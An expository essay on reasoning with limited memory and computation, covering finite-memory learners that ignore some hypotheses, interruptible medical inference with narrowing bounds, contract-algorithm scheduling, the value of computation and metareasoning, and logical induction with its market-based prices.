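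When memory is short, it can be better not to follow every truth. In Leung's simplest example there are three equally likely truths and three memory states. Picture a spinner that favours red, green or blue, with the favoured colour I times as likely as each of the others. One option is to guess the latest colour. The learner is then right with probability I/(I + 2), so the loss is 2/(I + 2). The other option is to ignore the possibility of blue and use all three states as a row for telling red from green, skipping every blue result. The learner is then always wrong if the spinner favours blue, but otherwise right with probability I²/(1 + I²), so the loss is 1 − (2/3) × I²/(1 + I²). At I = 1.5, the share of right guesses is:

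| The spinner favours | Following all three colours | Ignoring blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 42.9% | 69.2% |
| Green | 42.9% | 69.2% |
| Blue | 42.9% | 0% |
| Average | 42.9% | 46.2% |

The learner that follows all three colours loses 57.1%, and the one that ignores blue loses 53.8%. The two losses are equal when I² − 4I + 3 = 0, which gives I = 1 and I = 3. Ignoring blue is better between these values, where the signals are noisy. Following all three colours is better above 3. At I = 5, for example, it loses 28.6%, compared with 35.9% for ignoring blue.

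This compares only two rules. Leung also has a more general result for problems with as many memory states as truths, where that number is even and all truths are equally likely and equally easy to detect. Among rules that treat every truth they follow the same way, the best ones ignore some truths whenever I is below a threshold. The threshold is about 2.7 for four truths, 4.7 for six and 6.7 for eight, and it grows with the number of truths. A lopsided rule that follows every truth but gives some of them more memory might do better still, and this is hard to rule out because finding the best rule overall is generally intractable.

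When the truths differ, the learner should ignore those that are very unlikely or matter very little. If two truths are very hard to tell apart, it should ignore one of them, because separating them would take many states and still leave the learner unsure. Leung suggests that this is why investors may treat analysts' forecasts as independent when the analysts are copying each other. A strong market with independent forecasts looks much like a moderately strong market with copied ones.

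For any fixed problem, a learner with enough memory should not ignore any of the truths. But more memory does not help if the number of truths grows just as fast. In that case, if no signal becomes close to conclusive, a learner following any rule ends up ignoring almost all the truths. If the probability is also spread widely over the truths, the loss approaches 100%. If memory grows faster than the number of truths, for instance as the square of that number, and the truths remain distinguishable, the loss approaches zero.

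### Lasting disagreement on shared evidence

Two ideal Bayesians who start with the same probabilities and see the same evidence always agree, but two learners with little memory may disagree forever. If there are four possible truths, one learner might ignore the first two and the other the last two, so they would never make the same guess. Leung proves that such complete disagreement is possible in big worlds for learners with different starting beliefs or goals. In small worlds, it fades as memory grows.

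Unequal memory alone can cause disagreement. Suppose truth 1 has a probability of 36% and truths 2 and 3 have 32% each, and that the signals separate 2 from 3 much better than they separate either from 1. A learner with a single memory state cannot learn anything, so it always guesses 1 and is right 36% of the time. A learner with two states can ignore truth 1 and only try to tell 2 from 3. If it is right 90% of the time when one of them is true, it is right 57.6% of the time overall. Telling 1 from 2 instead would be better only if it were right at least 85% of the time when one of those two is true. The two learners share the same starting beliefs, goals and evidence, and each makes the best use of its memory, yet they never agree. So disagreement between two programs does not show that either has reasoned badly given its memory.

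### Two kinds of open-mindedness under a memory limit

One of the two parts of open-mindedness, never ruling out a hypothesis for good, can reduce accuracy in these results. The learner that ignores blue has no state in which it guesses blue, so no evidence can bring it to that answer, yet it is more accurate than the learner that follows all three colours. A larger learner could reconsider blue after a run of failed predictions, but detecting such a run takes memory states, and this learner has none to spare.

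An average can also obscure a serious failure. This learner, for example, is wrong every time the spinner favours blue. If recognising blue were especially important, the learner should ignore red or green instead. The designer therefore has to know in advance which mistakes would be worst.

The case for staying able to revise one's beliefs is stronger. Wilson considers a learner with five states and the coin that is right two times in three. If the learner can never leave the states at the ends of the row, its error rises from 1/17 to 1/5, which is no better than with three well-used states. The best rules therefore allow revision, but make it so slow that an observer could easily mistake the learner for a closed-minded one. Hu's nearly conclusive signals are an exception, because there it can be best to ignore all further signals.

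### What the results assume

All of this assumes the truth stays fixed. If the coin's bias could change, a learner that took 227 tosses to correct itself might always be out of date. Monte and Said study that problem in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*.

The results also concern long-run performance and mostly don't cover how long a learner takes to reach it. Leung shows that they still hold for a learner that gives slightly less weight to later payoffs, but not for an impatient one. The results assume that the designer knows how likely each signal is under each truth, but the learner can make mistakes in following the rule. In Leung's star, even a learner that often slips to a neighbouring state gets close to the Bayesian as its memory grows.

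The count of memory states leaves out the memory that holds the rule, which matters if the rule can change over time. Berg and colleagues recall that Cover designed a four-state learner whose error goes to zero, because its rule depends on the number of tosses so far. But tracking that number requires a clock with unlimited memory.

Choosing between a few hypotheses is also much easier than estimating a quantity. In *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2022), the learner has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its rule divides the states into groups, each with its own estimate. Within a group, the learner waits for a run of heads or tails, uses it to judge whether the true frequency is higher or lower, and moves to the neighbouring group. With S states, the best achievable average squared error is proportional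 to 1/S in the worst case, so halving the typical error takes four times as many states. To get within about one percentage point, a learner needs on the order of 10,000 states, or about 13 bits. That is still very little memory, but even a forecaster who only wants to quote the right overall frequency needs more of it for each extra digit.

Finally, these learners have unlimited evidence, but having too little memory can make the amount they need enormous. The computer scientist Ran Raz proved this for parity learning, in which the learner has to find a secret string of n bits. Each example gives it a random selection of positions and tells it whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. A learner that can store about n examples, which takes about n² bits, can solve them as a system of equations. A learner with much less memory could try every possible string in turn, but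 there are 2^n of them. Raz showed that any learner, whatever its method, needs either a memory that grows with the square of n or a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, even though the examples contain no noise.

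## A diagnosis program that can be interrupted at any moment

Hellman and Cover's coin learners, which have almost no memory, have unlimited time to gather evidence. A medical program may have plenty of memory but no control over when it has to answer. In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz described such a program in an intensive-care unit. A patient has breathing problems, and the program must decide whether to respond with a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a particular condition, which the program computes from a belief network. More computing makes the probability more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath while the program runs.

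Horvitz's solution was to put a value on each possible answer and reduce it for delay. Suppose that, without any delay, the answer available after one minute would be worth 60 points and the answer available after five minutes would be worth 90. If each minute takes away 5% of the remaining value, the answers are worth 57 and 70, so the program should compute for five minutes. If the patient is in a critical state and each minute takes away 20%, they are worth 48 and 29, so it should answer after one minute. The best method can change too, because a method that quickly finds a rough answer may beat a slower, more precise one. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, a crude rule stored in advance may be best.

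### Bounds that narrow with time

This approach needs an inference method that gives a useful answer even when it is stopped early. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2013), a paper from 1989, describes one for belief networks. These networks are hard to solve when they contain loops, meaning that more than one path connects the same two variables. The method picks a few variables that together break every loop, so that the rest of the network is easy to solve once their values are fixed. It has to solve the network for every combination of those values, so n yes-or-no variables lead to 2^n subproblems. The final answer is the average of the subproblems' answers, each weighted by the probability of its combination given the evidence.

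The program solves the heaviest subproblems first. It gets a lower bound on the final answer by assuming that every unsolved subproblem has the answer 0, and an upper bound by assuming that they all have the answer 1. If w_i is the weight of subproblem i and p_i its answer, then

lower bound = Σ w_i × p_i, over the solved subproblems

upper bound = lower bound + Σ w_i, over the unsolved subproblems

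The gap between the bounds is therefore the total weight of the unsolved subproblems. Suppose there are four, with weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and their answers are 90%, 80%, 20% and 0%:

| Subproblems solved | Lower bound | Upper bound | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 69% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 72% | 77% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 72% | 72% | 72% |

If treatment is right whenever the probability is above 60%, the program can recommend it after solving two subproblems, because the other two cannot bring the probability below 69%.

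How fast the gap closes depends on the weights. Fifteen yes-or-no variables give 32,768 subproblems. Solving 6% of them leaves a gap of 0.94 if they all weigh the same, but solving the heaviest 6% leaves a gap of only 0.31 if each variable independently has a 75% chance of being true. For a network of 37 intensive-care variables, one way of breaking the loops gave 108 subproblems of about five seconds each, or nine minutes in total. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 2022), another paper from 1989, found in tests on the same network that the gap typically halved about every 36 seconds. At that rate, it falls to a tenth after two minutes.

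New evidence can arrive before the program has finished processing the old. The exact weights of the subproblems are then unavailable, so the program has to bound them too, which loosens its bounds on the answer.

### Why an honest interval is a form of calibration

If someone stops the program after two subproblems and it reports only the midpoint, 79%, the doctor cannot tell that the computation is unfinished. The interval from 69% to 89% shows that it is unfinished and how far the result could still move. The final result always lies inside the interval, no matter when the program is interrupted, so the program can be fully confident in it. Other methods estimate the answer by random sampling and give intervals without this guarantee. They can still be calibrated, meaning that their 95% intervals contain the final result 95% of the time, including when the run is cut short.

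The midpoint has no such guarantee. In the table, it is two points away from the final answer after one subproblem but seven points away after two. A program that must act on a single number should use the average of the possible final answers, weighted by their probabilities. This average equals the midpoint if, for instance, all values in the interval are equally likely, but not in general. If unsolved subproblems tend to have low answers, the midpoints will be too high on average.

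An interval from 0% to 100% is also always correct, but it is as uninformative as a forecaster who says 60% every time, so a good interval has to be narrow as well as correct. The guarantee covers only the computation, so if the network contains wrong probabilities, even a very narrow interval can be far from the true frequency of the disease.

Bounded conditioning is open-minded in the sense that it never rules out a diagnosis merely because it ran out of time. This is because it allows the answer to an unsolved subproblem to be anything from 0 to 1.

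### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Bounded conditioning is an *anytime algorithm*, a procedure that returns an answer whenever someone stops it, and usually a better answer the longer it has run. The term comes from *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988), which also requires that pausing and resuming the procedure take almost no effort. One of the paper's examples is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so objects come into view at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each object before the object reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right.

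A *performance profile* describes how good an answer will be after each amount of computing time. A program that produces nothing until it has finished has a profile with a single jump. Other profiles rise at a constant rate or have diminishing returns, rising quickly at first and then more and more slowly. When several objects share a deadline and all their profiles have diminishing returns, the robot can simply spend each moment on the object where that moment brings the largest gain. If another second would raise the chance of a correct classification from 60% to 70% for one object and from 80% to 84% for another, it should work on the first.

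### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

Many programs can't be interrupted like this. A *contract algorithm* has to be told in advance how much time it will get, and it may return nonsense if it is stopped sooner. An *interruptible algorithm* doesn't need to be told, but contract algorithms are typically easier to write and maintain. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs the algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time for each run, and keeps the answer from the last run that finished. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) develops this method further.

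With contracts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the 4-second contract ends at second 7 and the 8-second contract at second 15. If someone stops the system just before second 15, all it has is the 4-second answer. With advance warning, it could have run a single contract of almost 15 seconds, so the lack of warning costs a factor of nearly 15/4 = 3.75. Just before second 31, the factor is nearly 31/8 = 3.875. In general, when the last finished contract took 2^i seconds and the next is about to end, the factor is close to

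(2^(i+2) − 1) / 2^i = 4 − 1/2^i

So the factor approaches 4 but never reaches it. If each contract is b times as long as the one before, the factor approaches b²/(b − 1) by the same calculation. This is 4 when b is 2, and 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. Slower growth wastes more time on repeated runs, while faster growth means a longer wait for the next answer. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) reports that no other kind of schedule has a better worst case than doubling.

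The factor of four applies to computing time, not to the quality of the answer. A processor four times as fast makes up for the lost time completely, and if returns diminish quickly, that time might have improved the answer only slightly. The guarantee holds only if nobody interrupts the system before its first contract ends.

A system can do better if it can predict when it will be interrupted. If it expects an interruption at second 15, contracts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are ideal because the 8-second contract ends exactly then. For other predicted times, the system can stretch or shrink all the contracts so that one of them ends at the right moment. This lowers the factor to two if the prediction is right and keeps it at four or less if the prediction is wrong. But the factor is still almost four if the interruption comes a split second early.

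Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore give the system a probability distribution over stopping times instead of a single guess. They prove that it can then get arbitrarily close to an average factor of 4 × ln 2, about 2.77, while keeping the worst case at four. For the hardest distributions, small errors in the prediction now worsen performance only slightly. A system that represents its uncertainty about the deadline in this way gives up some best-case performance for more reliability.

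### The value of computation

When nobody interrupts a program, it has to choose for itself when to stop. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each further step of a game-playing program's search as an action with an expected value. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the resulting decision minus the cost of computing. In a simple case,

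value = chance of changing the decision × average gain from the change − cost

Suppose the diagnosis program could compute for ten more seconds. There is a 20% chance that this would lead it to a recommendation that is 15 points better, but the delay would subtract 2 points. The expected net gain is 0.2 × 15 − 2 = +1 point, so it should continue. If the chance later falls to 5%, the expected net gain is 0.05 × 15 − 2 = −1.25 points, and it should stop. The break-even chance is about 13%.

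Computation that cannot change the decision is useless, however much it would improve the program's beliefs. Horvitz and colleagues apply this to a 75-year-old woman who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the decision is whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, it may be hard to wean her off it, and a long hospital stay could expose her to pneumonia. Delaying a ventilator she needs could lead to cardiac arrest. These risks determine how probable respiratory failure must be to justify the ventilator. The program keeps narrowing its bounds on that probability as long as the expected benefit to the decision exceeds the expected harm of waiting. In sample cases, the probability could cross the threshold for treatment well before the computation was complete.

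### When deciding how long to think takes too long

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Deciding whether that estimate is worth the time would take more, and so on without end. This is a version of Morton's metaresource catch. Horvitz noted in 1987 that designers have to stop the regress by capping the effort put into *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about how much to reason and about what.

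Metareasoning can be hard even for a program that can predict its own performance perfectly. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company that has one night to compute better delivery routes for three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save in each city after any number of hours of computing. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan because some computations bring no savings until they have run for a while. They prove that dividing the time is NP-hard in general, since it is like packing a knapsack with items of different sizes and values. The problem becomes easy if every computation has diminishing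 returns from the start.

Choosing what to find out is also hard. In another example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, and has time to test two of them before digging. Given the example's odds and rewards, it should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should then test for gold, which is worth more, and otherwise for copper. The best plan therefore has to cover every possible result. Even when each option allows only a single yes-or-no test, working out which test to do first is NP-hard.

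One common remedy is to judge each step as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used this shortcut and soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining far fewer of them. But they showed that the shortcut isn't valid in general. Suppose ten more seconds could not change a diagnosis, but twenty seconds would have a 50% chance of a change worth 15, and each ten seconds of delay reduces the value of the result by 2. Twenty seconds are then worth 0.5 × 15 − 4 = +3.5, but a program that looks only one step ahead values the first ten seconds at −2 and stops. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), optimal metareasoning is intractable, but some metareasoning can be better than none.

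Another remedy is to measure in advance how fast the program's bounds narrow. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that their medical program could do this while idle, by simulating plausible patients and storing the results. When a real patient arrives, the program can look up a stored profile instead of computing one. This works to the extent that the simulated patients resemble the real ones.

### Agents that learn when to compute

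Designers can also train an agent to control its own computation. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) modifies DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games. Standard DQN makes 12 decisions per second. The modified version, Compute DQN, also chooses how long to repeat each action, up to eight times the usual duration, and receives a small penalty for every decision. It learned to make 3.6 decisions per second on average, yet scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 games. The change in score ranged from a 487% gain to a 30% loss, depending on the game. In the table-tennis game Pong, it tends to make more decisions just before it has to hit the ball and fewer once the ball is heading back to the opponent.

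The higher scores may have causes other than better use of computation. Both programs trained for 40 million decisions, so the one that decided less often played more of each game. However, Orenstein and colleagues found that the games where computation fell the most were not necessarily those where scores improved. When they raised the penalty, Compute DQN kept playing Pong well with very few decisions, but its scores in two other games fell.

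Compute DQN saves computation by acting without looking. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose how long to plan while a game continues. Its planner simulates possible futures, and a small network called a gate sets how long the planner runs, from one to four frames of Pac-Man, Tetris or Snake. A fast reflex network supplies the moves until the plan is ready. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate's setting, so any benefit comes from better timing rather than more computation. In timed versions of Hex and Go, the board stays still during planning, but the player's clock keeps running.

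The gate beat every fixed planning time in all five games. It also worked without retraining when the game and the agent ran on separate processors in real time. It avoids the regress in practice because running it once takes far less computation than running the planner's search.

The best fixed setting can also depend on what is measured. Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, studied robots that carry out one part of a plan without feedback while they compute the next. A longer part gives the robot more time to compute but makes it go longer without feedback. Among the fixed settings tested in 300 simulated navigation runs, committing to five steps at a time gave the highest success rate, while committing to one step gave the highest total reward. A learned policy that varied the number of steps had a higher success rate and a higher total reward than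 either.

These learned controllers come closer to Morton's idea of a virtue than an explicit value-of-computation formula does. A trained gate estimates how much planning a situation deserves when there isn't time to work it out. But like any trained ability, this one depends on the situations in which it was trained.

### When more computation stops helping

The word "usually" in the definition of an anytime algorithm covers several kinds of failure. Dean and Boddy point out that information can go out of date. If a robot photographs a moving object and analyses the picture for too long, the object will have moved by the time the robot has an accurate estimate of where it was.

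A program can also keep improving by its own measure while its real performance gets worse. Many planners refine a plan by improving its predicted score, but the prediction comes from an imperfect model of the world. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) constructs pairs of problems on which the predicted score improves in the same way but the best stopping points differ. A rule based only on the predicted score must stop at the same point on both problems, so it stops at the wrong point on at least one.

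Stopping when progress stalls can be a mistake too. A route-planning program may swap two connections at a time until no swap helps, then improve again by swapping three at a time. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) analyses a model in which whether to stop a run should depend on its *headroom*, the gap between its best score so far and a reference score for the task. It can be worth continuing a stalled run that has a lot of headroom, or stopping a run that has just improved but has little headroom left. Rules that stop a run after a fixed time without improvement don't account for headroom, so they stop some runs too early.

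To stop at a good time, a program needs estimates of how much its answer could still improve and how quickly its method usually improves it. Bounded conditioning computes bounds that limit how far the answer can still move, and therefore how much it can improve. Most methods have no such bounds, so the program must estimate the possible improvement from past runs on similar problems.

The program must also check that its measure of progress still tracks success, which it can do only by comparing its predictions with what happens. Magnino and colleagues' robots measure how far objects end up from where the planner expected them. The robots also track how soon the plan might become unsafe and whether a few of the simulated plans stand out from the rest.

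The program has to be given an estimate of how much harm delay causes. In Horvitz's intensive-care example, an experienced physician had to make that estimate before the patient arrived.

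## A reasoner that bets on calculations it has not finished

Bounded conditioning leaves the answers to unsolved subproblems open, but sometimes a reasoner needs a single probability for the result of an unfinished calculation. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) imagine a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Probably no machine can compute that digit. If the reasoner has no other way to predict it, the digit seems to be worth 0.5, so the sensible choice is the sure 0.6.

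But the digit's value follows from the definition of π, and a long enough calculation would reveal it without any new observation. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with uncertainty about the physical world, such as whether a coin that someone else tossed landed heads, which no amount of thinking can settle.

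Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 1, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is 0, the Bayesian must give "the digit is 1" a probability of zero. A probability of 50% is wrong either way, and the theory provides no way to correct it except computing the digit. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the law should apply only once the reasoner has proved the implication, but this doesn't settle what the probability should be until then.

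The usual argument for the laws of probability is that only a reasoner who obeys them is safe from a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the reasoner considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. This argument has the same problem. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't, so complete safety requires knowing every logical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues require their reasoner to be safe only from opponents with limited computing power.

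### A market in mathematical claims

The theory of *logical induction* treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Prices can change once per numbered step, called a "day". A theorem prover produces a growing list of theorems as the days pass. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

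A *trader* is a program that places an order each day to buy or sell shares. The order can depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. The program's running time may grow from day to day, but no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems published so far don't rule out by simple logic. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth under these labellings never falls below some fixed floor but has no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market, and a *logical inductor* is any computable series of prices that meets it.

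If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader that bought one share a day would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents a day after that. This market therefore fails the criterion. Traders can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two claims is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

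*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a use for such prices in programs that decide whether to cooperate with another program by trying to prove that it will cooperate too. Within a fixed budget, such a program either finds the proof or gets no information. A logical inductor's price for "the other program cooperates" would give it a degree of confidence while the search continues.

### How to find the prices

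Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from an endless list that includes every polynomial-time trader. It makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down their orders so that no copy can lose more than its budget.
2. It adds all these orders together, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). With these weights, all the traders together can never lose more than $2.
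3. It searches for prices at which the combined order would gain at most 2^−n dollars, however the sentences turn out.

The gains allowed in the third step add up to less than $1 over all days, so the combined trader cannot exploit the market. If any single trader could exploit it, the combined trader could too, because the other traders' losses of at most $2 could not cancel an unlimited gain. So no trader can exploit the market.

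Suitable prices always exist because the theory only allows traders to place orders that change continuously with prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders want to buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and they want to sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Because their orders change continuously, there is a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that such prices also exist for many sentences at once. If there is one such sentence for each day, their prices approach 50 cents.

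The algorithm finds the prices by trying one possible list after another until it reaches one that works, which makes it extremely slow.

### What a logical inductor learns

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but would take centuries to run on the hundredth input. Suppose also that this rule can be proved for any single input by running the program, but has no general proof. A logical inductor will learn to assign a probability near 1 to the rule holding for input n by day n, however long the program takes to run. In general, if a polynomial-time program can list provable sentences, one per day, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the price instead kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy each time, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and repeat this forever.

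The inductor also learns how sentences are related. As n grows, the day-n prices of "the output for input n is 0", "it is 1" and "it is 2" approach a total of $1, even if the inductor can't determine which is true. But the theorem does not give a date by which any of this happens.

For claims without a usable pattern, the inductor learns frequencies. If a fraction p of the claims are true, and no selection method available to the traders can pick out ones that are true more or less often than that, the price approaches p. So the inductor's probability for "this distant decimal digit of π is a 7" approaches 10%, if such digits really are this hard to predict.

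The *calibration* theorem covers series of sentences that a polynomial-time program can list and that the prover eventually proves or disproves. If the inductor prices infinitely many of these sentences between, say, 79 and 81 cents on their day, and the share of those that are true converges, it converges to a value within that range. If the share doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to the range or arbitrarily close to it.

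The weaker guarantee matters when truths come in clusters. Suppose the first sentence depends on whether one distant digit of π is even, the next 10 all depend on another digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But if the first three clusters are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the fifth is false, the share falls to 9%. The inductor will look badly calibrated most of the time even though its prices are sensible. If there is time to work out whether the earlier sentences are true before pricing the next one, a stronger theorem guarantees that the average difference between prices and outcomes goes to zero.

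*Non-dogmatism* corresponds to the part of open-mindedness that consists in never ruling out a hypothesis for good. If a sentence can't be disproved, its price approaches a limit above zero, and if it can't be proved, the limit is below $1. To see why, imagine a trader with $1 that buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1, and no theorem would ever show that they were worthless. The limit is also at least

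C × 2^−k

where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed constant. Simple claims therefore have a higher minimum.

This protects a sentence only in the limit. On any given day, the algorithm assigns probability zero to all but finitely many sentences, including many that nobody has refuted. Unlike a Bayesian, a logical inductor can later raise a probability from zero, so it can be open-minded without storing every hypothesis at once.

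Non-dogmatism also has a drawback. In the example of the slow program, the prices of the individual cases approach $1, but the price of the general rule stays below $1 even in the limit because the rule has no proof. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can both become certain of every such rule after seeing all its instances and have logically consistent beliefs in the limit.

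### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Bayes' rule describes how to respond to an observation, but a logical inductor can also change its probabilities because it has thought for longer. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* explains this with a philosophy that Richard Jeffrey began developing in the 1950s for other reasons. Jeffrey dropped the assumptions that only observations can justify a change of belief, that a reasoner becomes certain of what it observes, and that observing something leaves the probabilities conditional on it unchanged.

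Dropping only the assumption of certainty leads to *Jeffrey's rule*. If the probability of E changes to q, the new probability of any other claim A is

q × P(A given E) + (1 − q) × P(A given not E)

Suppose a quick test shows that a large number is 95% likely to be prime. An encryption key made from it is 98% likely to be secure if the number is prime and 10% likely if it isn't. After the test, the probability that the key is secure is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 93.6%.

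Radical probabilism also lets the conditional probabilities change, as they might after further thought. The standard objection is that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who departs from Bayes' rule. Demski replies that this works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the reasoner will update. A reasoner that can't predict the result of its own calculation has no fixed plan for the bookmaker to exploit.

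The reasoner's beliefs still have to settle down. If its probability for a claim kept rising above 60% and falling below 40%, a bookmaker could buy low and sell high forever. A Bayesian's beliefs don't always settle. Suppose a Bayesian thinks a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with equal probability, but the coin is actually fair. Heads and tails will be level infinitely often, which brings each hypothesis back to 50%, and the next toss always moves it to 67% or 33%. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair solves this, but a sequence of 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on would again keep the probabilities from settling. A Bayesian can keep adding hypotheses, but Demski argues that no reasoner can store a complete description of the world it is part of.

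Logical induction also resembles scientific practice in some ways. A trader can ignore most questions, as a theory of the tides does, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the learner might observe. A trader also has to bet before the result is known, and scientists likewise value predictions made in advance. But scientists also give a theory some credit for explaining old evidence, as they did when general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. And logical induction offers little guidance on how to invent a good theory, since it just goes through every polynomial-time method in turn.

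### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

A logical inductor produces probabilities, not decisions. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, adding a rule that picks the action with the highest expected reward isn't enough, because it is unclear what the inductor should believe about the results of actions it doesn't take. Their theory, *bounded inductive rationality*, is about learning to make good choices directly.

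In each round, an agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average. This is a one-sided form of calibration.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further behind the promises.

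An auction satisfies both requirements. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the lower of its promise and its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Its bid also serves as the agent's estimate. Every hypothesis gets an allowance each round. The allowances shrink so that the average amount paid out per round goes to zero, but each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit.

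Suppose there are two hypotheses and the choice is between a sure 0.6 and a distant binary digit of π, with a new digit in each round. The bold hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9. The cautious one recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Both start with a wealth of 1 and receive an allowance of 0.12/t in round t. If the first two digits are 1 and 0, the auction goes like this:

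| Round | Bold bid | Cautious bid | Reward | Bold wealth afterwards | Cautious wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 1.22 |

In the first round, the bold hypothesis pays 0.90, wins 1 and receives an allowance of 0.12, so its wealth rises to 1.22. In the second, it pays 0.90 and wins nothing. By the third, it can no longer afford to outbid the cautious hypothesis. But its allowances add up, and in round 17 it can outbid the cautious hypothesis again. If that digit is 0, its next chance comes around round 2,450. The tests become rarer but never stop, so the agent stays open to the hypothesis while losing less to it over time.

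Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can predict only the average of an option's payoffs, it will earn at least that average in the long run. If the sure payment varied from round to round, the agent would learn to bet on the digit when the payment was below 0.5 and to take the payment when it was above 0.5.

They also prove a theorem about running time. Suppose the hypotheses are all the programs that need at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t. Then there is an agent that meets both requirements and needs on the order of

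g(t) × q(t)

steps, where q(t) can grow as slowly as one likes but must grow without limit. This agent starts with a few hypotheses and gradually admits more. An agent that needs only on the order of g(t) steps can't meet the requirements, as long as it keeps facing real choices and giving estimates below 1. If it could, some hypothesis could simulate the agent, promise a reward of 1 and always recommend an option that the agent wasn't going to choose. The agent would then never test it. So the agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it judges.

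### The missing deadlines

The main objection to both theories is that their guarantees hold only in the limit, which a machine with a fixed budget never reaches. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor. A machine could therefore produce nonsense for a billion days and then be switched off without violating the criterion. Their algorithm also has no limit on its computing time per day.

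No program can even calculate a deadline for every sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any tolerance, and calculate a day after which the price would stay within that tolerance of $1 if the sentence were provable. One could then find out whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price is ever outside some tolerance after the deadline for that tolerance. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below $1. But no program can determine in general whether a sentence of arithmetic is provable. A program could still calculate deadlines for a narrower class of sentences.

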